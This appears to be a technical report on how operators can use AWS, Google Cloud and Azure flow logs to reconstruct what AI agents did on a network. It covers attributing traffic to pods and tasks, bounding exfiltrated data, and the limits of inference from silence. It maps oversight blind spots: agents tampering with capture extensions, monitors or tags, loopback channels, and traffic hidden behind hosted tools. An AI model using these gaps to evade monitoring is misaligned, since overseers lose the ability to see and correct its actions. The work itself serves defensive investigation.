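On a machine with several network interfaces, a mirroring policy covers only the interface in the network where the policy applies, according to Google Cloud's *Packet Mirroring*. If the agent's machine has a second interface in another network, the operator needs another policy for that interface.

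Mirrored copies can also go missing when traffic is heavy. On AWS, they share bandwidth with the machine's other traffic. If a machine receives one gigabit per second and sends one, mirroring both directions brings the total to four gigabits per second. Once the machine exceeds its limits, AWS drops mirrored packets before ordinary ones, so the mirrored copy of a large upload is more likely to have gaps than that of a small one. AWS may also cut off the end of a large packet's copy if the machine receiving the copies can't accept the full packet plus the headers that mirroring adds.

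On AWS, customers can detect data missing from the mirrored copy by comparing it with the flow log. If the flow log shows 50 gigabytes going to an address and the mirrored copy contains only 30, the copy is incomplete. Sampling makes this comparison less exact on Google Cloud, but it reports how many mirrored packets it dropped for each machine.

According to Microsoft, Azure's packet capture tool needs the Network Watcher extension, which runs inside the virtual machine. An agent with administrator rights on that machine might be able to stop or interfere with the extension. Packet capture can add useful detail, but it is less independent of the agent than the flow log.

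## Which machine, container or agent does a record point to?

A flow record identifies the network interface where the provider captured the traffic. It has no field for the process, user account or agent session behind a connection, because packets don't carry that information and the provider doesn't look inside the guest. If an agent is the only program using an interface, the interface is a good stand-in for the agent. If the agent shares the interface with another agent, a backup tool and an updater, the record doesn't show which of them made the connection.

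Containers add a further difficulty, because the software that connects them to the network often rewrites their addresses before the provider captures anything.

### One connection from a container to the Internet

Many operators run containers with Kubernetes, a system that spreads them over a group of machines called nodes. Its smallest unit is the pod, one or more containers that share an address. AWS's Kubernetes service is EKS, and Google's is GKE.

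Suppose an agent in a pod on EKS runs a script that connects to a website at 203.0.113.5. With the default settings, and with a node that has its own public address, the source address changes twice:

| Point on the path | Source address | What it identifies |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the pod | 10.0.1.37 | The pod (the operating system also knows the process and user) |
| At the node's interface, where AWS captures the traffic | 10.0.1.10 | The node |
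| At the website | 198.51.100.20 | The node's public address |

Once a packet leaves the operating system, it no longer identifies the process or user that sent it. If it is going to an IPv4 address outside the VPC, it also stops identifying the pod. According to AWS's *Amazon VPC CNI*, pods by default take secondary addresses on the node's interfaces. AWS's *Enable outbound internet access for Pods* explains that a network plugin on the node replaces the pod's address in this traffic with the node's primary one. If 20 pods on the node contact outside websites, all 20 appear in the flow log under that address, 10.0.1.10.

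Address translation also complicates the earlier advice to log each connection's five-tuple with the tool call that opened it. A monitor inside the pod would log 10.0.1.37 as the source, but the flow record would have 10.0.1.10, and the source port may differ too. The monitor should therefore run on the node, where it can log the connection's addresses and ports before and after translation.

### Recovering the original address on AWS

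Even when the node doesn't translate addresses, the default AWS fields may not identify a pod. When traffic goes to a secondary address, AWS records the interface's primary address in dstaddr, and only the optional pkt-dstaddr field contains the original destination. For traffic sent from a secondary address, srcaddr likewise contains the primary address, and the optional pkt-srcaddr field contains the original source.

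AWS gives EKS pods as an example of when these fields help, but only "for communication within a VPC". The restriction makes sense because the plugin, by default, keeps the pod's address only for traffic inside the VPC. For outside destinations, it changes the packet header before AWS reads it, so pkt-srcaddr can contain only the node's address. The two fields can therefore show which pod contacted an internal database, but not which pod contacted an unfamiliar website.

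An operator can change this by setting AWS_VPC_K8S_CNI_EXTERNALSNAT to true. Packets then leave the node with the pod's source address, and a NAT gateway translates it later. The pod's address should then appear in pkt-srcaddr in the node's records. AWS recommends this setting anyway for pods in private subnets that reach the Internet through a NAT gateway. It isn't available on Windows nodes, and it makes no difference for pods configured to use the node's address. IPv6 clusters don't need it, because AWS doesn't translate IPv6 addresses there.

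An investigator still has to match the address to a pod. An answer on AWS re:Post gives a command that lists pods' current addresses, but warns that they can change when a pod restarts or moves. An investigator who runs the command a day after an incident may get the name of a different pod, so the operator needs to save timestamped copies of the list regularly.

In another AWS re:Post thread, a customer was looking for an offending pod, but the flow log contained only the node's address, 192.168.47.183. The reply was that flow logs alone generally can't identify a pod's traffic. That is true of external traffic with the default settings, but too pessimistic for traffic within a VPC or for clusters that leave address translation to a NAT gateway.

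A transit gateway, which connects several VPCs, hides addresses much as the NAT gateway described earlier does. In an example from AWS, the gateway's record of a request lists the gateway's own address, 10.40.1.175, as srcaddr, and the client's address, 10.20.33.164, appears only in pkt-srcaddr. Someone with only this log in the default format, which omits pkt-srcaddr, could mistake the gateway for the client.

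### Container fields for ECS tasks

ECS, AWS's container service, groups containers into tasks. According to the AWS post that introduced the awsvpc network mode, tasks originally shared the network interface of the machine they ran on. In awsvpc mode, each task gets its own interface and private address, even if several tasks run on one machine. *Amazon ECS task networking for Amazon ECS Managed Instances* describes an alternative, host mode, in which tasks share the host's network directly.

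Version 7 of the flow log format added ten fields for ECS, including the names or IDs of the cluster, service, task and containers. AWS fills them in only for tasks in awsvpc mode, where the interface ID already separates the tasks, so the fields mainly save the investigator from looking up which task had which interface. They would be most useful in host mode, where tasks share an interface.

A record's container IDs show which containers belong to the task, but not which one sent the traffic. A record has room for two IDs, which AWS defines as those of the first and second containers in the task. If a task has one container for the harness and another for the agent's code, a record of either one's traffic lists both. A third container in the task is never listed. AWS also doesn't guarantee the order of the two IDs, and a container that has stopped may still be listed while its task runs.

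AWS starts filling in the ECS fields only once it has received both traffic from the task's interface and the event that marks the task as running. If the event arrives late, the first records of a new task may lack these fields, though they should still include the interface ID. This matters for an agent that runs in a new task for only a few seconds. The fields also stay empty for tasks that another AWS account runs in a shared subnet.

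Fargate, which runs ECS tasks without giving the customer a machine to manage, always provides one network interface per task. AWS's *Amazon ECS task networking options for Fargate* says that from platform version 1.4.0, all of a task's network traffic goes through that interface and appears in the flow log. Up to version 1.3.0, the application's traffic went through the task's interface, but Fargate used a second interface of its own to fetch secrets and the login details for downloading container images. The customer's flow log omits the traffic on that second interface.

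### Tags and next hops

The tag fields in version 11 let operators add their own labels to each record. A flow log can include up to two tags each for machines, interfaces and Auto Scaling groups (sets of machines that AWS expands and shrinks automatically). An operator who gives each agent its own machine could tag the machine with the agent's name, which would then appear in every record for that machine. If two agents share a machine, a machine tag can't distinguish them.

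Tags can be missing or wrong during the first hour after a customer creates the flow log. AWS says they are then accurate to within a minute, except that several changes to one resource within the same second can leave old values in place for up to an hour. AWS doesn't let customers add fields to an existing flow log, so a customer who wants tags has to create a new log and wait an hour. Customers who do this in response to an incident should rely on interface IDs in the meantime.

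AWS encodes special characters in tags. In a test reported in Classmethod's *I Tried Out the New Metadata Fields in VPC Flow Logs* (2026), the tag flowlog-test-instance appeared as flowlog%2Dtest%2Dinstance, so a plain search for the original name would have found nothing. Anyone with permission to edit tags can also change what later records contain. If the agent has this permission, the operator should remove it or use the interface ID instead of tags.

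Next-hop fields identify the neighbouring interface on the path, which is the receiver for outgoing traffic and the sender for incoming traffic. In the Classmethod test, a load balancer's record included the interface ID of the ECS task behind it, which would previously have needed a separate lookup. For traffic through a regional NAT gateway, the fields gave the gateway's type and zone but no interface ID.

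These fields make it easier to follow a connection from one record to the next. But if traffic passes through an intermediate device, the fields identify that device and not the final destination, according to AWS re:Post. They are also mostly empty if the next interface belongs to another account, or if there is no next interface, as with an Internet gateway.

### Pods on Google Cloud and machines on Azure

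Google Cloud can add a pod's name to a record, along with its namespace (a subdivision of the cluster) and the workload that controls it, such as a job or a deployment. An operator who runs each agent as a separately named job could therefore find its traffic by name. Whether the name appears depends on where the traffic goes:

| Traffic | Source address in the record | Pod details |
|---|---|---|
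| Pod to a pod on another node | The sending pod's | Both pods |
| Pod to a pod on the same node, intranode visibility off | No record | None |
| Pod to the Internet, default settings | The node's | None, only the node and cluster |
| Outside client to a pod, through a load balancer and another node | The client's on the first hop, the node's on the second | Receiving pod, on the second hop only |

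As on EKS, records of Internet traffic lack the pod's details because the node replaces the pod's address with its own. In Google Cloud's example, a pod at 10.4.0.3 sends 1,224 bytes to 203.0.113.1, but the record has the node's address, 10.0.12.2. To get the pod's details, the operator can configure the node to leave pod addresses unchanged and use Cloud NAT, Google's NAT service, for Internet traffic.

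In the case shown in the last row, an investigator who reads only the record of the second hop could conclude that another node in the cluster contacted the agent's pod, although the request came from outside. With container-native load balancing, the load balancer contacts the pod directly, so there is no second hop and the record has the load balancer's address as its source.

Intranode visibility sends traffic between pods on the same node out through the VPC network and back, so that Google can sample it. Google Cloud's *Setting up intranode visibility* says it is off by default on Standard clusters and on by default in Autopilot clusters, where Google manages the nodes. The feature doesn't support Windows nodes, and if pods have several networks, it covers only the default one.

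Google has to recreate the nodes to turn this setting on in an existing cluster. Recreating them could destroy files and process information that an investigator needs, so it is safer to turn the setting on before an incident. Sampling still applies to this traffic, and in Google's test exercise the entry for a short web request shows zero bytes sent.

An Azure record has the interface's MAC address and a target resource ID, which identifies the resource that the customer chose to log. In the sample record in Microsoft's documentation, that resource is the whole virtual network, so the ID doesn't show which machine is involved. The investigator has to look up which machine had the interface with that MAC address, so an operator who often deletes machines should keep an inventory of them and their MAC addresses. The format has no field for a container or pod.

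### Traffic that never reaches a logged interface

Programs on one machine can communicate through the loopback address (127.0.0.1), which the operating system handles without using the network card. Containers in the same Fargate task can also use loopback, and containers on the same host can often reach each other through a virtual network inside the host. The provider sees none of this traffic, so two agents on a shared machine could exchange files or instructions without creating a flow record.

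Loopback also affects records of traffic that leaves the machine. If an agent sends its web requests through a proxy on the same host, the flow log has only the proxy's outbound connections. The recorded destination is correct, but even a monitor that matches connections to processes would attribute the traffic to the proxy rather than the agent.

Agents also use tools that run elsewhere, such as a hosted browser, a code sandbox or another company's tool server. When an agent asks a hosted browser to open a website, the agent's machine connects only to the browser service. The browser then connects to the website from the service's network, and any flow record of that connection belongs to the service's account. So even if a log shows an agent contacting only one approved browser service, the agent could have visited almost any website.

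Some services can run inside the customer's network instead. Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is an AWS service with a Runtime that hosts agents, a Browser that lets them use the web, and a Code Interpreter that runs their code. AWS (2025) announced in September that all three can connect to a customer's VPC. AWS's *Configure Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Runtime and tools for VPC* explains that AWS then creates network interfaces in the customer's subnets. It recommends turning on flow logs to monitor them.

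This requires VPC mode. The Runtime has two network modes, PUBLIC and VPC, and the Code Interpreter has a third, SANDBOX. Jinno (2026), in *I confirmed the behavior of ENIs when running Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Runtime*, notes that the Runtime uses PUBLIC mode by default, which runs the agent on a network that AWS manages and creates nothing in the customer's VPC. The customer's flow logs then have no interface to record. Customers configure each tool separately, so an operator could put the Runtime in the VPC but leave the Browser outside it, and the flow logs would omit all the browsing.

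In VPC mode, agents with the same subnet and security group share one network interface. Jinno tested this with ten runtimes in two subnets, and AWS created only two interfaces. He then sent 2,148 requests in about two minutes. The 768 that succeeded each had a separate session, which AgentCore runs in its own small virtual machine, but there were still only two interfaces, with the same two addresses. When he redeployed with one runtime in a different security group, that runtime got two interfaces of its own.

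His test agents only echoed their input, so the experiment shows how many interfaces AWS created but not what the flow records of busy agents look like. Two agents behind one interface would have the same interface ID, and probably the same source address. Giving each agent its own security group, even with identical firewall rules, is a simple way to separate them, but it doesn't separate two sessions of the same agent.

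An AgentCore interface can also remain for up to eight hours after the customer deletes the agent. This gives an investigator some time to look up the interface's settings, but its presence doesn't prove that the agent still exists.

For other hosted runtimes, the operator needs to find out whose network the agent and each of its tools connect from, and how many agents share a network interface.

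### Two agents on one machine

Suppose two agents, A and B, run in containers that share the interface of one AWS machine. The operator logs the optional fields and finds this record:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| interface-id | The machine's only interface |
| instance-id | The machine |
| srcaddr and srcport | 10.0.2.20, port 41822 |
| dstaddr and dstport | 198.51.100.7, port 443 |
| packets and bytes | 48 packets, 31,400 bytes |
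| start and end | 14:02:11 to 14:02:15 |
| tcp-flags | 3 (SYN and FIN) |
| instance-tag | agents |
| ecs-task-id | - |

Neither agent was supposed to contact 198.51.100.7. The flags show that the machine, not the remote address, opened the connection. The record doesn't show whether A, B or some other program on the machine did so. The machine's tag applies to both agents, and the ECS field is empty because the containers share the host's interface.

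According to the action logs, agent A started installing a software package at 14:02:05, and agent B was running local tests throughout. The address appears in neither log. An installer is a likely source of an unexpected connection, but B's tests could also have run code that uses the network. If the operator has a DNS query log, it may contain the name that led to the address, and finding that name in the package's files would be further evidence that A's installer made the connection. A host monitor that recorded which process used port 41822 could settle the question, provided neither agent was able to alter the monitor's log.

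The operator could have avoided most of this work by deploying the agents differently:

| Deployment | Does the flow log separate A from B? |
|---|---|
| Two processes or containers that share a machine's interface | No |
| Two ECS tasks in awsvpc mode, or two Fargate tasks | Yes, by interface |
| Two EKS pods on one node, default settings | No, for outside addresses |
| Two EKS pods, with translation at a NAT gateway and pkt-srcaddr in the log | Yes, if the operator saved the pods' addresses |
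| Two GKE pods on one node, default settings | No, for outside addresses |
| Two GKE pods, with translation by Cloud NAT | Yes, by pod name |
| Two AgentCore runtimes with the same subnet and security group | No |
| Two AgentCore runtimes with different security groups | Yes, by interface |
| Two virtual machines | Yes, by interface |

With one ECS task per agent, the record would have contained the interface ID of either A's task or B's, and the version 7 fields could have added the task ID. The operator would also need to keep a log of which agent ran in which task and when. Providers reuse private addresses, so the interface ID is safer than the address for matching old records. If an agent works on several unrelated jobs, starting a new task for each job also separates the jobs' records.

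A separate interface for each task identifies the task that sent the traffic, but not whether it came from the agent, the package installer or another program the agent started. Separate interfaces also can't distinguish the two agents' traffic after it passes through a component they share. If A and B send all their web traffic through one proxy on another machine, each task's records show connections to the proxy, and the connection to 198.51.100.7 appears only at the proxy's interface. Tracing that connection to a task requires the proxy to log which task made each request.

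## What can a flow record establish about what an agent did?

Microsoft's sample Azure log records the download from 104.16.218.84, described earlier, in enough detail to test a range of claims. The virtual machine at 10.0.0.6 opened the connection from port 36776 to port 443 at 09:00:17 UTC, and the connection ended 5.45 seconds later. The machine sent 22 packets totalling 2,217 bytes and received 33 packets totalling 32,466 bytes.

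If an AI agent had been running on that machine, an investigator could make some claims about the connection with near certainty and others hardly at all:

| Claim | How well the record supports it |
|---|---|
| The machine exchanged packets with this address | Very well |
| It sent at most about 1,300 bytes of content over this connection | Very well |
| It contacted the organisation that holds the address | Well, but the holder may only host other people's sites |
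| It used encrypted web traffic | Fairly well, judging by the port number |
| It visited a particular website | Poorly, if several sites share the address |
| It only read data | Poorly |
| The agent uploaded a small file | Hardly at all |
| The agent meant to do it | Not at all |

### Was there a real exchange?

Azure counted packets in both directions at the machine's interface, which is hard to explain without a real exchange. A program can put a false source address on the packets it sends, but the replies then go to that address, and the program can't open a TCP connection without receiving them. The 33 packets that came back are therefore good evidence that the machine was using 10.0.0.6.

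Something at the other end answered, but it may not have been the server at 104.16.218.84. Some operators route outbound traffic through a proxy that intercepts connections and answers in the server's place. The proxy's replies carry the server's address, so the flow record at the machine's interface looks the same either way. An operator with such a proxy would have to check its log to find out whether the proxy contacted the server.

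The record also contains the name of the firewall rule that allowed the connection, DefaultRule_AllowInternetOutBound. The name suggests a default rule that lets machines connect to any Internet address. If so, the firewall could have allowed the connection without anyone having approved this destination.

A single record can disprove some accounts of what happened. This record would disprove a claim in an agent's summary that nothing on the machine used the network between 09:00 and 09:05. It wouldn't disprove a claim that the agent itself stayed offline, because another program could have opened the connection.

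Several records together can suggest what kind of program was active. The sample has two connections to 40.74.146.17 that started about 0.6 seconds apart, each with three packets and 705 bytes out and four packets and 4,569 bytes in. A program probably made the same request twice and got the same reply, as an automatic status check might. An agent working through a varied task would produce exact repeats less often, although it could by retrying a failed command.

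### How much data can have left?

Byte counts are most useful for setting an upper limit. A TCP packet sent over IPv4 has at least 20 bytes of IP header and 20 bytes of TCP header, and Azure's counts include headers. Subtracting the smallest possible headers gives the largest possible payload:

```
payload sent ≤ bytes sent − 40 × packets sent
             = 2,217 − 40 × 22
             = 1,337 bytes
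```

The true figure is almost certainly lower. If the connection used TLS, the opening exchange alone would have taken several hundred of these bytes.

Azure's byte counts probably also include the 14-byte Ethernet header that carries a packet across a local network. In another connection in the sample, the machine received two packets totalling 1,580 bytes. One was probably the server's SYN-ACK, which is typically 52 bytes. That would leave 1,528 bytes for the other packet, more than the usual limit of 1,500. With an Ethernet header on each, the packets would be 66 and 1,514 bytes, which add up to exactly 1,580. If Azure does count these headers, the machine sent at most 1,029 bytes of payload to 104.16.218.84. Microsoft doesn't confirm that it does, so 1,337 bytes is the safer limit.

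Under either limit, this connection could have carried a password, an access key or a short message, but not a photograph, a customer database or a typical code repository. As plain text, 1,337 bytes can hold about 200 English words, or more if compressed.

The same method gives a range for the data received. IPv4 and TCP headers can each be up to 60 bytes long, so with an Ethernet header the overhead is at most 134 bytes per packet. The machine therefore received between 28,044 and 31,146 bytes of payload, possibly including some resent data. An agent's claim to have downloaded a two-gigabyte dataset over this connection would be false, as would a claim that the server never sent anything back.

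A flow record's byte count is better for setting an upper limit on how much data was sent than for estimating a file's size. Headers, encryption and resent packets can only increase the count, so an estimate has to correct for them but an upper limit doesn't. A file larger than the count can't have been sent whole unless a program compressed it first.

Byte counts also limit how much data a whole machine could have sent over its logged connections. Suppose an operator is worried about a 40-gigabyte customer database, and the outbound records of the agent's machine for that week total 300 megabytes. The full database can't have left over those connections unless something compressed it to less than one 130th of its size. This holds even if the data was split over a thousand connections or recipients, because the total includes them all.

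An upper limit is valid only if it includes every record of the traffic in question. The Azure connection meets this condition because it has no continue tuple between its begin and end tuples, so the end tuple covers the whole connection. For a long connection, the investigator has to add up all the tuples, or on AWS the records from every aggregation interval. If AWS marks an interval SKIPDATA, meaning it skipped some records, the total is no longer an upper limit.

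Google's counts give much weaker limits for small transfers because they are estimates from sampled packets. If this connection had left a Google host that samples 1.06% of packets (the 90th percentile host in the earlier estimates), the 22 outgoing packets would have had a 79% chance of leaving no record. If there was an outgoing record, it would most likely have come from one sampled packet, which Google would have counted as about 94. The record could have shown zero bytes if that packet was a bare acknowledgement, or as many as 126,000 if it held the entire payload.

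An investigator can still calculate an upper limit on the true traffic, with 95% confidence. If there were enough traffic for Google to sample more than 4.7 packets on average, the chance of sampling one or none would be less than 5%. At a sampling rate of one packet in 94, a record based on one sample therefore represents at most about 450 packets. That is up to 0.65 megabytes on the 90th percentile host and about 5 megabytes on the 99.9th. These figures assume that the customer keeps all log entries.

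Google's estimates are much more accurate for large transfers than for small ones, so its log can support a claim that a machine sent no more than about 1.5 gigabytes, but not that it sent no more than 1.5 kilobytes.

### Which organisation and which website?

Public registries list the organisation that holds each block of Internet addresses, so anyone can look up who holds 104.16.218.84. An Azure record doesn't name the holder, but the asn value in a Google record usually identifies it. For an old record, the investigator should look for registry data from the time of the connection, because address blocks change hands.

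The holder of an IP address is often a company that carries traffic for others, such as a cloud provider or a content delivery network (CDN). A CDN serves copies of its customers' websites from its own servers. If a CDN holds the address, the record shows that the machine contacted the CDN, but the website could belong to any of the customers who share that address.

A server that hosts many websites at one address uses the name in the request to identify which one a visitor wants. In a TLS connection, the visitor's program normally sends this name unencrypted in the opening exchange, in a field called Server Name Indication (SNI). Someone who captures whole packets can usually read the name, but a flow log omits it because it is part of the payload.

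This difference is easy to miss in research on what an eavesdropper can learn. In *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents*, Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2025) infer what a user asked a research agent from the domain names of the websites it visited, which the eavesdropper gets from DNS lookups or SNI. Their abstract, however, describes the evidence as visited IP addresses and timings, which would make it similar to a flow log. The researchers also warn that CDNs can hide some of the visits.

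Shared addresses also weaken allowlists. If an approved documentation site and an unapproved file-sharing page use the same CDN address, a firewall rule that permits the address lets the agent reach both. The operator can't tell from the flow records which one the agent used. To distinguish them, the operator needs a firewall or proxy that checks domain names.

The address can still rule out websites. If a site's name didn't resolve to 104.16.218.84 on the day of the connection, an ordinary visit to that site doesn't explain the record. A resolver query log may show the name the machine looked up just before connecting, which narrows the search much further.

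Even when the destination is certain, the agent may have been using it to reach another service. In *ANT*, a dataset of agent traffic, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) describe a run of the coding agent Claude Code with a DeepSeek model. Its web searches produced mostly traffic to the model provider, because Claude Code passes searches on to it. But when the agent fetched a particular page, the machine made its own DNS lookups and downloads. In a flow log, a search on a forbidden subject could therefore look like more communication with the model.

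In two of the five kinds of task that Li and colleagues recorded, between 57% and 59% of the traffic was with the model provider. Some of that traffic may contain the operator's files. When an agent reads a document, the harness normally sends the document's text to the model with the next request. If the model runs elsewhere, the flow log records this as outbound data to the provider. Such uploads are a normal part of how the agent works, so an investigator looking for a leak can't tell from size alone whether a large one is harmless or suspicious.

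### Does port 443 mean encrypted web traffic?

The protocol number 6 in the Azure record comes from the packet headers and establishes that the machine used TCP. Port 443 only suggests that the connection carried encrypted web traffic. A remote-login server or a tunnel carrying other traffic can also use port 443, and people sometimes choose it for these purposes because most firewalls leave it open.

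AWS's encryption-status field also relies partly on the port number. According to AWS, the value 2 means that an application encrypted the traffic, and 3 means that AWS's Nitro hardware encrypted it as well. AWS guesses that an application encrypted the traffic if it uses TCP port 443 on an interface or gateway endpoint, two kinds of private route to AWS services. For encrypted clusters of Redshift, AWS's data warehouse, the field relies on whether the service's settings require TLS.

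The field can also make encrypted traffic look unencrypted. AWS counts traffic as application-encrypted only in these endpoint and Redshift cases. If AWS fills in the field for an ordinary encrypted visit to an outside website, the value should therefore be 0, "not encrypted", even though TLS protects the content. The code NX in the Azure record can mislead in the same way.

Most connections to port 443 carry web traffic, and a 32-kilobyte reply within a few seconds is consistent with fetching a page. A reasonable working assumption is that the Azure record shows web traffic. The assumption is least reliable for deliberately disguised traffic, where it matters most, because using port 443 makes other traffic look like web traffic. An operator who needs to be sure can send all outbound connections through a proxy that rejects anything other than web requests.

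### Which account, and what did the agent do there?

A flow record that names a cloud service may not show exactly what the agent contacted. According to AWS, if the address ranges of several of its services overlap, the record shows only one of them. Some names also cover an enormous number of possible destinations. "EC2", the service through which customers rent virtual machines, could mean any customer's server, and "CLOUDFRONT", AWS's CDN, could mean any website that uses it.

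Google's service names are more specific, such as pubsub.googleapis.com for its messaging service, though the name may have been picked at random from several. On either cloud, the name doesn't identify which account or storage bucket the agent reached.

The network's configuration can fill this gap. An AWS operator can route storage traffic through a gateway endpoint with a policy that allows only the operator's own buckets. In the optional traffic-path field, 7 stands for a gateway endpoint, 8 for an Internet gateway, and 2 for either. An upload with the value 7 almost certainly went to one of the operator's buckets, because the policy blocks requests to any others. The value 2 wouldn't support this conclusion, since the upload could have gone through the Internet gateway. The investigator also has to check that the policy was in force at the time of the upload.

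Comparing bytes sent with bytes received usually distinguishes a large download from a large upload, but it doesn't distinguish between small requests, such as listing files and deleting one.

In the Azure connection, the machine received nearly 15 times as many bytes as it sent, which could reflect a download or a form submission that returned the next page. The 1,337 bytes it sent are enough to post a comment, approve a payment or delete a code repository. A low byte count limits how much data could have left the machine, but even a small request can do harm.

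A small upload is equally hard to confirm because an ordinary web request also sends data. It normally includes information about the visitor's program, and often cookies, which identify a returning visitor. These can take up most of a kilobyte, about the size of a short configuration file. For a request to a cloud service, an API audit log may show whether the agent uploaded anything. For an outside website, the evidence would have to come from the site's own log or the agent's action log.

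### What can packet sizes and timing reveal?

Researchers have inferred far more from encrypted traffic than the claims above suggest, including the topic of a conversation with a language model. Nearly all of these methods need the size and time of each packet, which flow logs don't keep because they combine packets into summary records.

*Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025), a Microsoft study, shows why individual packets contain so much information. A language model writes its answer in small pieces called tokens, and many services send each token or small group of tokens as soon as it is ready. Encryption hides the text but adds a roughly constant number of bytes to each piece, so packet sizes still vary with the length of the text. The pauses between packets also vary with how the model produces the answer.

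The researchers wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and sent each version 100 times. They mixed these with up to 11,716 unrelated questions, recorded the encrypted replies and trained programs to recognise the money-laundering questions. They did this for 28 models and projected that, for 17 of them, an eavesdropper could find 5% to 20% of the money-laundering conversations with no false alarms, even if only one conversation in 10,000 was about money laundering.

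Padding packets, grouping tokens and adding extra packets each made the method less accurate, but none stopped it. Although nobody designed flow logs as a defence, they remove much more information than any of these measures. McDonald and Bar Or's programs use the sequence of sizes and pauses within one answer, which a flow record reduces to a few totals.

*Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a paper on finding unapproved agents on company computers, reports that earlier work led by Weiss used token lengths to reconstruct the text of 27% of an assistant's responses and infer the topic of 53%. That method also requires data on individual packets, because token lengths can't be recovered from a flow record's byte total.

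The clearest evidence of how much flow logs lose comes from Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*. They tried to identify which of ten language models had answered a question, first using all their measurements of the encrypted traffic and then using one group of measurements at a time. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time.

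| Measurements used | Correct model | Does a flow record contain them? |
|---|---|---|
| All 168 | 95.7% | Only a few |
| Bursts (runs of packets in one direction) | 94.2% | No |
| Packet sizes | 87.8% | Only the average |
| Times between packets | 66.5% | No |
| Order of packets | 48.0% | No |
| Packet and byte rates | 47.8% | Only the average |
| Total volume and direction | 30.2% | Yes |

Accuracy fell to 23.1% with only the total size of the response. Pouryousef and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tried to tell which of six kinds of prompt a user had sent, such as a request for code or a summary. Accuracy was 67.4% with all measurements of the response and 37.1% with its volume alone, compared with 16.7% for guessing.

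These results suggest that totals carry some information, but too little to identify one conversation reliably. Results from real flow logs would probably be worse. In the experiment, the observer knew where each exchange began and ended, and every answer came from one of ten known models. A flow record can combine several requests, and an agent's machine may use a model missing from the training data.

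*Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) uses a method closer in form to a flow log. Its program, AgentPrint, divides the traffic between a user and a hosted agent into fixed-length time windows and counts the packets and bytes in each. AgentPrint identified which of 50 agents a person was using with 86.7% accuracy, and which of five kinds of activity the agent was performing with 94.1% accuracy.

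AgentPrint relies on how traffic rises and falls during a conversation. For example, image generation produces some text, then a pause, then a large burst of data. A one-minute flow record could merge all three. Google's default five-second intervals might preserve some of the pattern, but on a busy host, sampling would leave large gaps. Zhang and colleagues also monitored the connection between the user and the agent, whereas the flow log of an agent's machine mostly covers connections to models, websites and tools.

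Jeong and colleagues' method is more likely to work with an operator's logs. The research agents they studied visited so many websites that the list of sites revealed the subject of the prompt. One agent, GPT Researcher, visited an average of 65 to 78 domains per prompt, depending on the set of prompts. The researchers gave a language model five visit lists, each with the prompt that produced it, then asked it to guess the prompt behind a new list.

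Another language model graded the guesses from 0 to 1. In the main test, which used GPT Researcher and 20 prompts, the guesses scored 0.77 for describing the same kind of task but only 0.52 for naming the same subject. So the method often recovered what the user broadly wanted but was less reliable about the details.

Jeong and colleagues used the name of each domain, the time of the visit and the amount of data. An operator who keeps both flow logs and a resolver query log has roughly the same information, although cached lookups can be missing and AWS's start times can be off by a minute. The researchers didn't try their method on cloud logs, but an operator might well be able to tell that an agent was researching visas rather than medicines without reading the pages it fetched.

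The study's noise filter could also be useful. The researchers ignored well-known advertising and analytics services and any transfer under 7 kilobytes, because small transfers rarely came from real browsing. Of the five outbound connections in Microsoft's sample log, only the one to 104.16.218.84 is larger than that. A filter like this helps find what an agent was researching, but using it to look for a leaked password would be a mistake, because a password fits in a small transfer.

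According to *Detecting Shadow AI*, traffic analysis requires a capture point on the path and trained models for each agent and provider. It gives only a probability and doesn't identify the process or user behind the traffic. An operator could get the missing packet sizes by mirroring the traffic of an agent's machine. But an operator who can set this up in advance can usually also keep the agent's action log outside the machine, and that log is much easier to interpret.

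### Can traffic show what the agent intended?

Li and colleagues tested whether they could use traffic to distinguish malicious agent activity from ordinary work. They recorded 3,114 runs of agents on 20 tasks, three of which involved misuse: attacking a website, writing malicious code and trying to escape from a sandbox. They tried 13 existing traffic analysis methods, all of which used details of individual packets.

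The test had 189 harmless runs and 20 malicious ones, so a program that called every run harmless would have been right 90.4% of the time. All 13 methods were right more than 90% of the time, but seven of them found fewer than half of the malicious runs, and one of those seven, FlowLens, found only four. Deep Fingerprinting, one of the better methods, which researchers originally developed to recognise websites, found 17 and raised about two false alarms.

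Four methods detected nearly all the attacks on websites but none of the runs that involved malicious code or sandbox escapes. Attacking a website requires scanning it and sending it many unusual requests, which changes the traffic. Writing malicious code produces much the same traffic as writing any other code, because the harm is in the text, which is encrypted. Four other methods did fairly well on all three types of misuse, so malicious code and sandbox escapes also left some trace in the traffic, perhaps because the agents made repeated attempts and more calls to the model.

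A flow log lacks the packet details that these methods used, but it has the addresses, which Li and colleagues removed so that the programs couldn't simply learn them. The addresses may therefore make it useful for detecting misuse that involves many destinations. A scan of a thousand addresses should stand out in an AWS or Azure log, but a malicious script that the agent wrote and saved on its own machine would leave no distinctive record.

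Even if an investigator could identify exactly what the agent did, the flow record would not show why. The agent might have contacted 104.16.218.84 because its user asked it to or a web page it had read contained a hidden instruction. It might have installed a package that made the connection without its knowledge, or it might have been trying to get around a rule. Any of these could produce the same record of 22 packets out and 33 packets in.

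The agent's transcript, which contains its instructions, the text it read and the commands it ran, can distinguish between most of these explanations. For example, a hidden instruction should appear in the text of a page the agent read before it connected. The reasons a model gives for its actions are weaker evidence, since they may not be the real ones.

A series of flow records can make some explanations less plausible. If the firewall blocks a connection to a forbidden service and the machine then tries three other addresses of the same service on different ports, a mistyped address is no longer a convincing explanation. Automatic retries through backup servers would still be a plausible one, so the investigator would need to check whether any software on the machine is set up to do that.

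## When does a missing record show that nothing happened?

An operator who searches a week of flow records for 198.51.100.7 and finds nothing may want to say that the agent did not contact that address. This is an inference from silence, and it works only if contact would have left a record that the search would have found. For the whole week, that requires five things:

- Logging was on.
- It covered every network interface the agent used.
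- The settings kept this kind of traffic.
- Capture and delivery worked.
- Nobody deleted or altered the records before the search.

If one of these failed for even an hour, the contact could have happened in that hour.

### How much is silence worth?

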